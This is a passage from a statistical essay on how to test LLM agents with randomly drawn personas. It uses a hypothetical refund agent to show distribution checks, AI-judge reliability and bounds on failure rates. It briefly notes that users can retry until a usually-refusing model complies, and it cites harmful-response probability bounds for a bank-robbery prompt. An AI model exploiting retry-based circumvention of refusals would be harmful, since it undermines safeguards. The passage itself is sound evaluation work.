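The choice of model can also matter more than the persona. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) simulated social networks in which each agent had its own persona and ran on one of several models. With two models in a network, the model explained 10.2 percent of the variance in how many comments an agent's posts attracted, and the persona explained 8.6 percent. With four models, the figures were 31.7 and 5.6 percent. Comments depend on how other agents react, so this is an indirect measure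 of an agent's own behaviour.

In some studies the persona belongs to the user. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) built psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users, each in several contexts. Differences between people accounted for only 26 percent of the variance, and the rest came from differences within the same person across contexts, much as in earlier research on human traits. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* also varied the user's (the complainant's) persona, which accounted for about 1.6 percent of the variance within a complaint. That figure therefore doesn't predict the effect of giving the system itself a random personality.

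### A safety defect or an orderly trait

Tosato and colleagues regard the variation they measured as a safety defect. They argue that a therapy or tutoring system must behave consistently, and note that both the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST treat consistent performance as essential. They say that people have a fairly stable picture of themselves, while a language model can simulate many personalities and may have no stable core. They also worry that, with a standard deviation above 0.3, rare answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as sudden shifts in behaviour across millions of conversations.

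The argument about extremes is weak. In the earlier example, a model answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other. The average is 4.1, so a 5 is three standard deviations above it, but that answer is neither rare nor alarming. Questionnaires also provide little evidence about harmful acts, and Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour.

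Larsen's data better support the claim that varied behaviour is a safety defect. If a model usually refuses but sometimes complies, its average refusal rate is little reassurance, because a user who can retry for free can keep asking. Among the 454 combinations of request and model that produced at least one compliant response, the median expected number of attempts before the first one was two.

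In Whole Trait Theory, by contrast, variation around a stable average is part of a trait. On this view, an agent's varied behaviour is not a concern in itself as long as its average and spread remain stable.

There is some evidence of such stability in models. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* reran GPT-4o-mini on identical complaints on a later day and found that 2.8 percent of the decisions changed, but the average remedy did not measurably move. Mehta found that his four models ranked in the same order of consistency on document questions and on programming tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

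However, the comparison with people holds only for the statistics. People's behaviour usually changes for reasons that others can understand, whereas a model's can change when the answers are relabelled from a to e, which has no human equivalent. Harry and colleagues also found that models gave similar responses whatever state the user was in. Models can therefore react to details that people would ignore, and miss differences that would change how a person responds. A stable average makes an agent's behaviour easier to forecast without making the individual changes reasonable.

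Consistency does not make an agent safe, either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores the consistency of results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the maximum, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The paper measures predictability separately, by checking whether an agent expresses more confidence on tasks where it succeeds than where it fails. Mehta found that three models' stated confidence was nearly useless for predicting errors, but that disagreement between repeated runs predicted them moderately well.

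### One response or a total, with and without the draw

Much of the dispute depends on what someone is trying to forecast. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, provide a clear example. They gave five small models 41 personas, such as "a lawyer" or "a religious person", and asked them about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They varied the persona prompt, the question prompt and the temperature, which gave 48 settings, and defined three measures of instability:

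- Accuracy instability is the average difference in a persona's accuracy between two settings.
- Outcome instability measures how much the ranking of personas by accuracy changes across settings, giving more weight to settings where their accuracies differ more.
- Question instability looks at which questions a persona gets right:

I_Q = 1 − (questions right in every setting) / (questions right in at least one setting)

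For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy differed by an average of only one percentage point between settings, yet question instability was 58 percent. Someone could forecast the model's total score almost exactly and still not know whether it would get a particular question right. This instability measure is strict, since one mistake in 48 settings is enough to make a question count as unstable. If the settings were independent, a question that the model gets right 99 percent of the time would still have a 38 percent chance of at least one mistake.

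*Same Facts, Different Remedy* found a similar contrast in decisions about money. The share of complaints that won money differed by at most half a percentage point between groups of complainants. But two versions of the same complaint, written in different styles, received different decisions about 3 to 6 percent of the time. For GPT-5-mini, 23 percent of complaints won money in some of the 36 styles but not in others. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in a group average, but they still affect whether individual complainants get refunds.

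The refund shop draws its agent's firmness at random, and disclosing the draw can make some forecasts more accurate. In the late-claim example, the agent refuses 10 percent of claims if the draw falls in the low firmness band, 20 percent in the middle band and 60 percent in the high band. The bands contain 16, 68 and 16 percent of draws, respectively. A forecaster who knows these figures but not the draw gives every claim a 24.8 percent chance of refusal. One who also knows the draw forecasts 10, 20 or 60 percent, depending on the band.

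The table gives the typical error of each forecast, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and actual numbers of refusals. For a single claim, the actual number is 0 or 1. The calculation assumes that the agent's decisions are independent once its firmness is known.

| What the forecaster predicts | Error without the draw | Error with the draw |
|---|---|---|
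| One late claim | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Ten late claims in one conversation | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 conversations with one claim each, a new draw for each | 43 | 40 |
| 10,000 conversations with one claim each, one draw for all | 1,578 | 40 |

Knowing which personality was drawn helps prediction most when many decisions share the same draw. When each conversation has its own draw, the prediction error without knowing the draws is only 43 refusals, less than half a percentage point.

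For a single claim, disclosing the draw improves forecasts slightly on average, but more for customers who get a firm agent. For those customers, it reduces the average squared error by about a third, from 0.36 to 0.24.

The variances calculated earlier are also the average squared errors for one claim: 0.160 for an agent fixed at a firmness of 5, 0.186 for the random agent with an undisclosed draw, and 0.162 once the draw is known. Disclosing the draw therefore recovers about 94 percent of the accuracy lost by making firmness random, but it can't remove the much larger error that remains even when firmness is fixed.

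Real models can respond to their personas strongly enough that knowing the persona helps predict their answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared people's survey answers with those of models given personas. With the total variance in people's answers set to 1, the variance left unexplained by 31 personal attributes was 0.81 for people, 0.255 for Gemini and 0.147 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's total variance was also lower, at 0.615. These figures imply that knowing the persona cuts the typical forecast error by about half for GPT-5-mini, compared with about 10 percent when the same attributes are used to forecast a person's answers.

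As a conversation goes on, the drawn personality level may describe the agent's behaviour less accurately, even though it still describes the agent's instructions. In *Stable Personas*, observers' ratings of the high-ADHD persona fell by 3.5 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns, although the model's ratings of itself hardly changed.

Telling the customer about the draw creates another problem, because a customer who sees a firmness of 7.1 could close the chat and start new ones until the number falls below 4. That would take about six attempts on average and reduce the chance of refusal to 10 percent. The shop could prevent this by keeping the same draw when a customer returns with the same claim, or by disclosing the number only after the decision.

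Even when a forecaster knows every draw, the forecasts are reliable only if the refusal rates stay the same. If the shop redesigned its claim form and the new layout changed how the agent read each case, forecasts for both single claims and totals could be wrong, even though the personality distribution had not changed.

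## Checking that the agent matches its declared distribution

Suppose the refund shop tells an outside evaluator that its agent's firmness has mean 5, standard deviation 1 and range 2 to 8. The claim could describe the firmness levels drawn at random or the firmness the agent expresses. Either could match the claim while the other doesn't, so the evaluator has to check both. The drawn levels are far easier to check, provided the shop logs them.

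### Testing the drawn levels

The evaluator can start with the range, because a single logged level of 8.3 would disprove the claim. Many distributions fit the three declared numbers, so the evaluator also needs to know that the program draws from a normal distribution and redraws anything outside the range. That determines the probability of every interval and the actual standard deviation, calculated earlier as 0.99.

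A chi-square test sorts the draws into intervals and compares the number observed in each, O, with the number expected, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here is the calculation for an invented log of 1,000 conversations, each with its own draw.

| Firmness | Expected | Observed | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 21.5 | 30 | 3.40 |
| 3 to 4 | 136.3 | 140 | 0.10 |
| 4 to 5 | 342.3 | 330 | 0.44 |
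| 5 to 6 | 342.3 | 335 | 0.15 |
| 6 to 7 | 136.3 | 138 | 0.02 |
| 7 to 8 | 21.5 | 27 | 1.43 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **5.5** |

If the shop's claim is true, the total will exceed 11.1 only 5 percent of the time. It will be 5.5 or more about 35 percent of the time, so a total of 5.5 gives the evaluator no grounds for rejecting the claim.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no intervals. At every firmness level x, it compares the share of logged draws at or below x with the share the declared distribution predicts, and takes the largest gap:

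D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

If the claim is true, D exceeds 0.043 only 5 percent of the time with 1,000 draws. Suppose the largest gap in this log is 0.02. This is below 0.043, so there is again no reason to reject the claim.

StatsRef's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* notes that the test assumes a random sample of independent draws. A shop that draws once per deployment would therefore have to supply logs from many installations. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) Test* warns that the declared distribution must also be fully specified in advance. An evaluator who estimates the mean and standard deviation from the log and then tests the log against those estimates will find a misleadingly small gap. The standard version also requires a continuous scale, so the chi-square test suits a program that rounds firmness to whole numbers.

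With enough draws, either test would expose a shop that had asked the language model to pick the number, since models rarely sample accurately from the distribution they are told to use.

### Putting the burden of proof on the shop

Passing these tests doesn't prove a match. Suppose the program actually uses a standard deviation of 1.2. The share of customers who get a firmness above 7 rises from 2.1 to 4.2 percent, but the largest gap between the true and declared curves is only 0.04. With 100 logged draws, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects the claim only if the observed gap exceeds about 0.13, so this program would usually pass.

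Lakens (2016), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, explains that a test that finds no significant difference may have had too little data to detect one. Treating such a result as proof of a match also gives a shop with something to hide a reason to keep fewer records.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming a mismatch until the data rule it out. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends a version in which the evaluator first states the smallest difference that would matter. The evaluator then runs two tests, one to reject the possibility that the true value is too low by at least that much, and one to reject the possibility that it is too high by at least that much. If each test allows a 5 percent chance of error, this amounts to checking that a 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the tolerance.

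Suppose the evaluator allows a difference of 0.1 in both the mean and the standard deviation. The mean must then lie between 4.9 and 5.1, and the standard deviation between 0.89 and 1.09. The 1,000 logged draws have a mean of 4.99 and a standard deviation, s, of 1.03. The approximate intervals are

mean: 4.99 ± 1.645 × s/√n = 4.94 to 5.04

standard deviation: 1.03 ± 1.645 × s/√(2n) = 0.99 to 1.07

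The shop passes both tests. With only 100 draws and the same averages, the intervals would be 4.82 to 5.16 and 0.91 to 1.15, and the shop would fail both, so keeping fewer records now makes it harder to pass. Even a program that matched its declaration exactly would have about a 12 percent chance of failing the test of the mean with 1,000 draws. Halving the tolerance would require about four times as many draws to keep that chance the same.

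A program can match the declared mean and standard deviation even if its distribution has the wrong shape, as does the one described earlier, which gives a tenth of customers a firmness of 8 and everyone else 4⅔. The evaluator can also set a tolerance for the whole cumulative curve. With 1,000 draws, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives 95 percent confidence that the true curve is within 0.043 of the logged one everywhere. The logged curve is within 0.02 of the declared one, so at the same confidence the true curve is within 0.063 of the declared one. To lower that bound to 0.05, the shop would need about 2,050 draws, assuming the observed gap stayed the same.

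Small differences at the top of the range may matter more than differences elsewhere. In the earlier example, nearly all the wrongful denials came from draws with a firmness above 7. The log has 27 such draws, or 2.7 percent, but the true share could be as high as 3.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the evaluator's limit were 3 percent, the shop would fail this check even though it passed on the mean and standard deviation.

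### Choosing what to measure in the agent's behaviour

To check the expressed trait, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as firmness. A personality questionnaire is easy to give, but the agent's answers may have little to do with how it acts.

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured traits from records of agents at work. They collected 345,667 runs and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task. A language model labelled short quotations from each step with behaviours such as planning, reasoning or executing. The researchers used these labels to calculate how often each behaviour occurred, what followed it and when it appeared in the run. They measured the agents' language separately with a word-counting program.

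This produced 318 candidate measures. After adjusting for the task and for the software that ran each model, the researchers kept the 79 that were stable within a task, carried over to other tasks and differed between models. They reduced these to six traits, which they named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

The six traits correlated only weakly with the models' self-reported Big Five scores, averaging 0.11 when sign is ignored. Energetic behaviour correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.07. The strongest correlation between a trait and its natural counterpart was 0.20, between responsible language and agreeableness, but it was opposite to the expected direction. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviours at around 0.30.

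The behavioural measures may explain some of this gap. An agent counts as "responsible" if it uses words such as "we" and "please", which captures only part of agreeableness. A human annotator also agreed only modestly with the model's labels on 56 steps (kappa 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the responsible and energetic scores come from word counts, so labelling errors can't explain their weak correlations.

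The Big Five may also suit people better than models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questionnaire items about things models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary responses. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. For deference and boldness, the traits closest to firmness, the correlations were −0.10 and 0.10. The questionnaire scores were very consistent from run to run, but that was not enough to make them match behaviour. The correlations are uncertain because only 25 models were tested.

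Questions about concrete situations work somewhat better than questions about the self. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built a test called TRAIT from 8,000 multiple-choice questions. One describes someone whose quiet walks have become social occasions and asks what the person should do, with two options that suit an extravert and two that suit an introvert. In a sample of 200 questions, two psychology professionals correctly identified which options indicated a high or low level of a trait 97.5 percent of the time.

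Lee and colleagues report that TRAIT is the most reliable of the tests they compared. On its Big Five questions, models changed their answers an average of 29.8 percent of the time when the researchers altered the instructions, the option order or the wording. The figure was 40.7 percent for a standard 44-item questionnaire and 30.3 percent for an earlier test written by a language model, so TRAIT was only slightly better than its closest rival. Averaging the answers to a thousand questions per trait should steady the total score, unless the changes all push it the same way. The eight models in this comparison were small or are now old, and the test records which options a model chooses, which may differ from how it acts.

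*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) warns that all such scores may be "prompt archaeology", the result of finding wording that happens to trigger a consistent pattern of text. Models have agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Lin's dual-validity framework therefore requires evidence both that a score measures the intended trait and that the experiment rules out other causes of any change in the score, such as a difference in prompt length.

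The weak correlations come from comparing different models, so they don't show whether one agent's answers would follow its drawn level. The answers probably would, since an agent with "firmness 7 out of 10" in its instructions can repeat that when asked how firm it is. Lin notes that a prompt that specifies too much may measure whether the model follows instructions. A questionnaire could therefore confirm the shop's distribution perfectly without showing how the agent treats a customer.

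A better test would give the refund agent a standard set of late claims that the policy leaves to its discretion. The evaluator could record how many it refuses, how much it offers and whether it gives way when the customer asks again. A published key would convert those actions into a score from 0 to 10, because "mean 5" means nothing without a defined scale. The evaluator also has to fix the mix of calm and angry customers, which strongly affected how firmly the agent acted in the earlier example.

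### How far to trust an AI judge

Some parts of firmness, such as tone, are hard to score with a simple rule, so evaluators often ask another language model to rate them. Contreras used three such judges. When he averaged the ratings for each model, the judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.55 for boldness but only 0.25 for deference. The judges' verbosity ratings also followed word count much more closely than people's did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.44).

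On one trait, responsiveness, the models' questionnaire answers correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If it is real, an evaluator who used an AI judge to validate a questionnaire could be reassured by their agreement even though neither reflects how people see the model.

The shop's claim also depends on absolute scores, which are harder for judges to get right than rankings. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four AI judges rated responses for empathy and helpfulness. Their reliability was 0.73 to 0.91 for ranking the models that wrote the responses, but 0.29 to 0.74 for agreeing on the scores. Two judges could both rank the refund agents correctly by firmness while one put the agents' average score at 5 and the other at 6.5.

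Asking the same judge again removes only its random error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) collected 50 judgements on each question and found that combining more than about 20 added little. A judge can also make the same mistake every time, and the best check on that is human raters who agree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses with an average correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them is unlikely to explain a large gap between their ratings and a judge's. Contreras's raters agreed far less about individual responses, which makes it harder to tell when a judge is wrong.

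*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and models agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5, so the shop might get better ratings by using that scale and then converting them.

Evaluators should check the judge on the trait they plan to measure. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* used an AI judge to score 53 traits but checked it on only three, by comparing it with another AI judge. The refund shop could have several people score a hundred transcripts for firmness, then check whether the judge's scores correlate with theirs and have a similar mean and spread.

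### Separating real spread from measurement error

Scores for the same personality vary even when they are unbiased, partly because the judge makes random errors. The scores therefore spread more widely than the personalities do, so an agent that matches its declared distribution can look more variable than it declared.

Suppose expressed firmness really has a standard deviation of 1 between personalities, and scores within one personality have a variance of 1.25. If the evaluator scores one conversation per draw, the total variance is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, and the observed standard deviation is 1.5. Between 4 and 5 percent of the scores will fall below 2 or above 8, although no personality's average falls outside that range.

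The evaluator can correct the spread by measuring each draw several times. The shop holds the drawn level fixed for k separate conversations, and the evaluator calculates two quantities. V is the variance of the average scores of the different draws, and W is the variance among scores from the same draw, averaged over the draws. The corrected variance is

σ² = V − W/k

With five conversations per draw, averaging cuts the error variance to 1.25/5 = 0.25, so the averages would have a variance of about 1.25. Subtracting the error variance gives 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, whose square root is the true standard deviation.

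The same figures give the score's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between personalities. It is 1/2.25 = 0.44 for one conversation and 1/1.25 = 0.80 for the average of five. Lin explains that a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. Here that limit is 0.67 for one conversation and 0.89 for five. Measurement error therefore makes the spread look too large and correlations look too small. Contreras corrected his correlations for this, and four of the five remained weak.

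Measuring the expressed trait this way takes many more conversations than reading levels from a log. With 200 draws and five conversations each, the 90 percent interval for the corrected standard deviation runs from about 0.90 to 1.10. A thousand logged levels gave an interval less than half as wide.

The repetitions must include every source of error that the evaluator wants to remove. Scoring one transcript five times captures only the judge's random error. Asking five questions in one conversation produces scores that differ too little, because the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Rerunning the same conversation with the same seed at a temperature of zero may show almost no error.

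The full correction is right only if the shop's declared spread refers to the average behaviour of each personality, because then all the variation within a personality counts as error. If the spread refers to individual conversations, only the judge's errors count, because customers experience how stubborn the agent actually is in their conversation, whatever number the program drew.

The correction estimates the standard deviation but can't show which extreme scores were errors, so it can't verify the range. It also doesn't help with a judge that scores everyone a point too high or avoids the ends of the scale.

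### When to test again

The distribution of drawn levels should stay the same until someone changes the code, but the expressed trait can change even if the shop does nothing, because the company that supplies the model may update it without notice. Lin warns that evidence of reliability "expires with each new version".

The changes can be large. Zhao, Gao and colleagues found that newer models were more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and used much less of the cooperative language the researchers call responsible (−0.68). If the shop moved its agent to a newer model, the agent might well sound curter than before at a firmness of 6.

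Behaviour can also drift within a conversation. Lin reports that responses become less stable as the context fills, and in *Stable Personas*, observers saw one persona fade over eighteen turns. If every agent drifted back towards the model's default, the spread of expressed firmness would shrink over the conversation, even though the logged levels stayed the same. The evaluator should score early and late turns separately and test each set against the declaration.

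The evaluator could repeat the test of drawn levels after any change to the code that draws them, and the test of expressed firmness after any change to the model, instructions, tools or refund policy. To help catch unannounced changes, the evaluator could also score 200 new conversations each month and compare them with 200 from the original test, using the same customer scripts and one conversation per draw.

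The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits this check because, as *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* notes, it responds to changes in both the location and the shape of a distribution. At the usual 5 percent threshold, twelve monthly checks would have up to a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The actual chance would be lower because every check reuses the same 200 original conversations. A 1 percent threshold cuts the upper limit to 11 percent. With an observed standard deviation of 1.5, the stricter check would still detect a shift of about 0.6 points in average firmness more than half the time. An alarm should prompt the full equivalence test. A year without alarms should also prompt it, because the monthly checks can all miss a small shift.

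An update to the judge can look like a change in the agent. The evaluator can tell them apart by keeping a set of old transcripts and scoring them again each month. If their scores shift, the judge has changed.

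## Testing whether the failure rate is below a limit

An agent can match its declared distribution perfectly and still break the shop's rules too often, so the evaluator needs a separate test for failures. At the refund shop, a failure is a conversation in which the agent denies a refund that the policy guarantees. In the earlier made-up example, the agent fails in 1 conversation in 100 when firmness is above 7 and in 1 in 100,000 otherwise, which averages to 1 in 4,500. The evaluator doesn't know these rates and has to infer them from test conversations.

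### Three promises about one agent

Suppose the shop promises a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. For an agent with a random personality, this could mean that the average rate over all draws is below the limit, that the rate is below the limit for every personality in the range, or that it is below the limit for at least a stated share of draws, such as 95 percent. The table applies each version of the promise to the refund agent and three variants.

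| Agent | Average below 1 in 1,000? | Every personality? | At least 95% of personalities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Yes (1 in 4,500) | No | Yes (97.9%) |
| Fails 1 time in 10 above firmness 7 | No (1 in 460) | No | Yes (97.9%) |
| Fails 1 time in 500 above firmness 6 | Yes (1 in 3,100) | No | No (84.2%) |
| Range cut at 7 | Yes (1 in 100,000) | Yes | Yes (100%) |

An agent that keeps the promise for every personality also keeps the other two promises. A low average only loosely limits the share of personalities with a high failure rate. If the average is 1 in 4,500, up to 22 percent of personalities could have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher. A larger share would by itself push the average above 1 in 4,500.

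The average failure rate matters most to a shop that redraws the personality for each conversation and wants to know how many complaints to expect. A shop that draws once per deployment keeps the same personality throughout, and its agent may fail often even if the average across other shops' agents is low.

All three promises also depend on which customers the agent serves. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability relative to a usage profile, which gives the probability of each kind of task in real use. A failure rate measured on polite customers with simple claims therefore applies only to that profile.

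### How many clean conversations a promise takes

In 1934 the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a method for turning a count of failures into limits on the failure rate. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to harmful responses. Suppose the evaluator sees x failures in n independent conversations. The upper limit is the failure rate p at which x or fewer failures would occur with probability α:

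Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n conversations fail. With α = 0.05, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below this limit. If there are no failures, only the k = 0 term remains, and the formula simplifies to

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs 29,956 conversations without a failure. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would complete that many without failing only 5 percent of the time. As an approximation, n conversations without a failure rule out rates above 3/n. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which leaves half of α for a lower limit and would raise the required number to 36,887.

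This test can reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 100,000 conversations has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by the limit, but it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 29,956 conversations. The evaluator can instead plan in advance for about 47,400 conversations and allow one failure. This gives the same confidence, and the good agent passes 92 percent of the time.

The same formula covers the promise about a share of personalities if we count personalities instead of conversations. If the evaluator draws 299 personalities independently and knows that each one's failure rate is below the limit, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of all draws have a failure rate below it.

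But each personality has to be tested to establish that it is below the limit. Showing with 95 percent confidence that one personality's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 conversations without a failure. A personality that is over the limit still has up to a 5 percent chance of passing, and allowing for this raises the number of personalities to test from 299 to 314. The total is about 940,000 conversations.

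Holding one conversation with each of about 300,000 newly sampled personalities would take less testing. If none failed, the average failure rate would be below 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence, so at most 1 percent of personalities could have a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher. Most agents that fail once in 100,000 conversations would not pass either test, because passing requires no failures.

### What control of the draw buys

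So far the evaluator has tested whatever personality the program drew, but the promise about every personality is much easier to test if the shop lets the evaluator set the firmness. Suppose the program rounds firmness to a whole number from 2 to 8, which leaves seven levels. If the evaluator runs 2,995 conversations at each level without a failure, or about 21,000 in total, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that every level has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Testing seven levels doesn't lower the confidence, because any level over the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing its own test.

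If the evaluator couldn't control the draw, level 8 would come up in only 0.5 percent of conversations, and the evaluator would need more than 600,000 conversations to collect enough at that level. If the program doesn't round, there are infinitely many levels, and testing seven of them can't rule out a jump in the failure rate somewhere in between.

Control also helps the evaluator find failures. An evaluator who tests the refund agent only above firmness 7 finds a failure about 45 times sooner than one who tests random draws. This is a good way to show that an agent is unsafe if the evaluator guesses correctly where the failures are.

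Testing only above firmness 7 does not reduce the number of clean conversations needed to bound the average rate, because even 30,000 clean conversations there provide no evidence about the other 98 percent of draws. Dividing the tests between the two groups doesn't help either. To claim an average below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 29,300 clean conversations at firmness 7 or below and 650 above it, roughly the same total as before.

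If failures never become less common as firmness rises, the average failure rate across both groups can't exceed the rate above 7, so tests above 7 can put an upper limit on it. But showing that the rate above 7 is below 1 in 10,000 still takes 30,000 conversations without a failure, and the refund agent would fail almost at once.

The evaluator can use fewer conversations only if they also know how steeply the failure rate rises. Suppose the rate above 7 is at least 100 times the rate elsewhere. A rate below 1 in 313 above 7 would then keep the average below 1 in 10,000, and about 940 conversations above 7 without a failure would be enough to show this. But the evaluator would need strong evidence for the factor of 100, and collecting it could take more conversations than the test would avoid.

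When failures do occur, concentrating the tests makes it cheaper to estimate their rate. The evaluator weights the failures as described earlier for a change of distribution, a method called importance sampling:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ f(Zᵢ) × P(Zᵢ)/Q(Zᵢ)

Z is the test case, f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of the case in real use and Q is its probability in the test. Suppose the evaluator runs half the test conversations with firmness above 7 and half with firmness at or below 7. Each failure above 7 then has a weight of 0.043, and each failure at or below 7 has a weight of 1.96. For the refund agent, this method needs about an eighth as many conversations as ordinary sampling to estimate the average equally precisely.

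*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to measure how often models get simple maths problems wrong. It turned each problem into a template with about 100,000 versions by changing the names and numbers. For each of three small models, it found a template where a single value accounted for more than 80 percent of the errors. For gpt-oss-20b, about 82 percent of the errors on a template about golf balls came from versions in which two-sevenths of the balls were blue.

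Their method starts with random versions, then repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the values that caused errors. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished between models that look identical on an ordinary test. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math and gpt-oss-20b were both more than 99.9 percent accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math failed 2.4 times as often.

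The estimate is unbiased only if Q gives a nonzero probability to every case that can fail, so Kim and colleagues always mix in some ordinary sampling. An evaluator who tests only above firmness 7 breaks this condition. Kim and colleagues also excluded combinations of model and template that produced too few errors to study. The reduction in testing they report therefore applies to failures that are rare but findable. If an agent never fails during testing, the evaluator doesn't know where to concentrate the sampling.

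### Many conversations from one draw

The 29,956 clean conversations have to be independent. If the evaluator draws 30 personalities and holds 1,000 conversations with each, the total is about the same but the test is much weaker.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average. For m conversations per draw, it is

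design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between personalities. For the refund agent's failures, ρ is only 0.0093. With 1,000 conversations per draw, however, the design effect is about 10.3, so 30,000 conversations estimate the average only as precisely as 2,900 with a fresh draw each.

The refund agent fails once in 4,500 conversations, so it should not pass a zero-failure test for a limit of 1 in 10,000. When every conversation uses a newly drawn personality, the agent passes about 0.1 percent of the time. When the test uses 30 drawn personalities for 1,000 conversations each, the agent passes 39 percent of the time, because in about half of such tests none of the 30 personalities has a firmness above 7.

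The shop can redraw the firmness very easily, so an evaluator who wants the average should ask for a new draw in every test conversation. Reusing a small set of customer scripts causes the same problem, since a thousand conversations based on ten complaints are mostly repeats. New complaints take more work to write than new firmness levels take to draw, so the number of complaints may limit the test.

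### Certain bounds for a single prompt

The methods so far have a 5 percent chance of error because they rely on sampling. An evaluator with access to a model's token probabilities can obtain limits on the failure rate that hold with certainty, but only for one fixed prompt at a time.

Nazeri and colleagues first show the limitations of sampling by giving one model the same prompt at two temperatures and calculating 99 percent Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability of harm. At a temperature of 0.7, they saw no harmful responses, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0, they saw four, and the interval jumped each time one appeared.

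Their alternative treats all possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The software explores the branches that look both probable and harmful, guided by a direction in the model's activations like those used for steering. When a partial response counts as harmful, the software adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. This relies on the rule that a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because each probability added comes from a different harmful response.

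In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the best ways to rob a bank. The method proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 1.3 in a million at a temperature of 0.4, and at least 1.8 in 100 million at 1.0. These bounds reflect only what the search found, so the smaller one doesn't mean that the model is safer at the higher temperature. Sampling with the same budget gave an interval from zero to about 10 percent at both temperatures. But the budget was only 1,000 tokens, which the interval's formula implies was enough for about 35 responses, so sampling had little chance of producing a narrow interval.

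A lower bound that holds with certainty can show that an agent's failure rate is over the limit, but it can't show that the rate is under it. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the search has found harmful responses with a total probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent is over the limit. If their total probability is only 1 in a million, the agent could be under or over the limit, because the responses the search hasn't explored could all be harmless or all be harmful.

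*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also provides an upper bound on the failure rate, which is needed to prove safety. Its software always explores the most probable unfinished response, and separately totals the probability of responses that satisfy the rule, responses that violate it and responses it hasn't resolved. Suppose that for one message to the refund agent these totals are 60, 1 and 39 percent. The failure rate is then certainly between 1 and 40 percent, which is above a limit of 1 in 1,000. To prove that the agent met that limit, the software would have to find responses that satisfy the rule and total at least 99.9 percent, which is rarely practical for long replies.

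The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. Given the same budget as a sampling method on tests of privacy, insecure code and toxic text, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky. The guarantee covers sampling at a temperature of 1 and requires a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same response.

For the refund agent, a fixed prompt means one firmness level, one set of instructions and one customer message. If the program rounds firmness to one of seven levels, the evaluator could calculate a bound for each level and average the bounds, weighted by how often the program draws each level. This would give a bound on the average over personalities that is certain to hold, but only for that message and the agent's next reply.

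### Testing over a distribution of prompts

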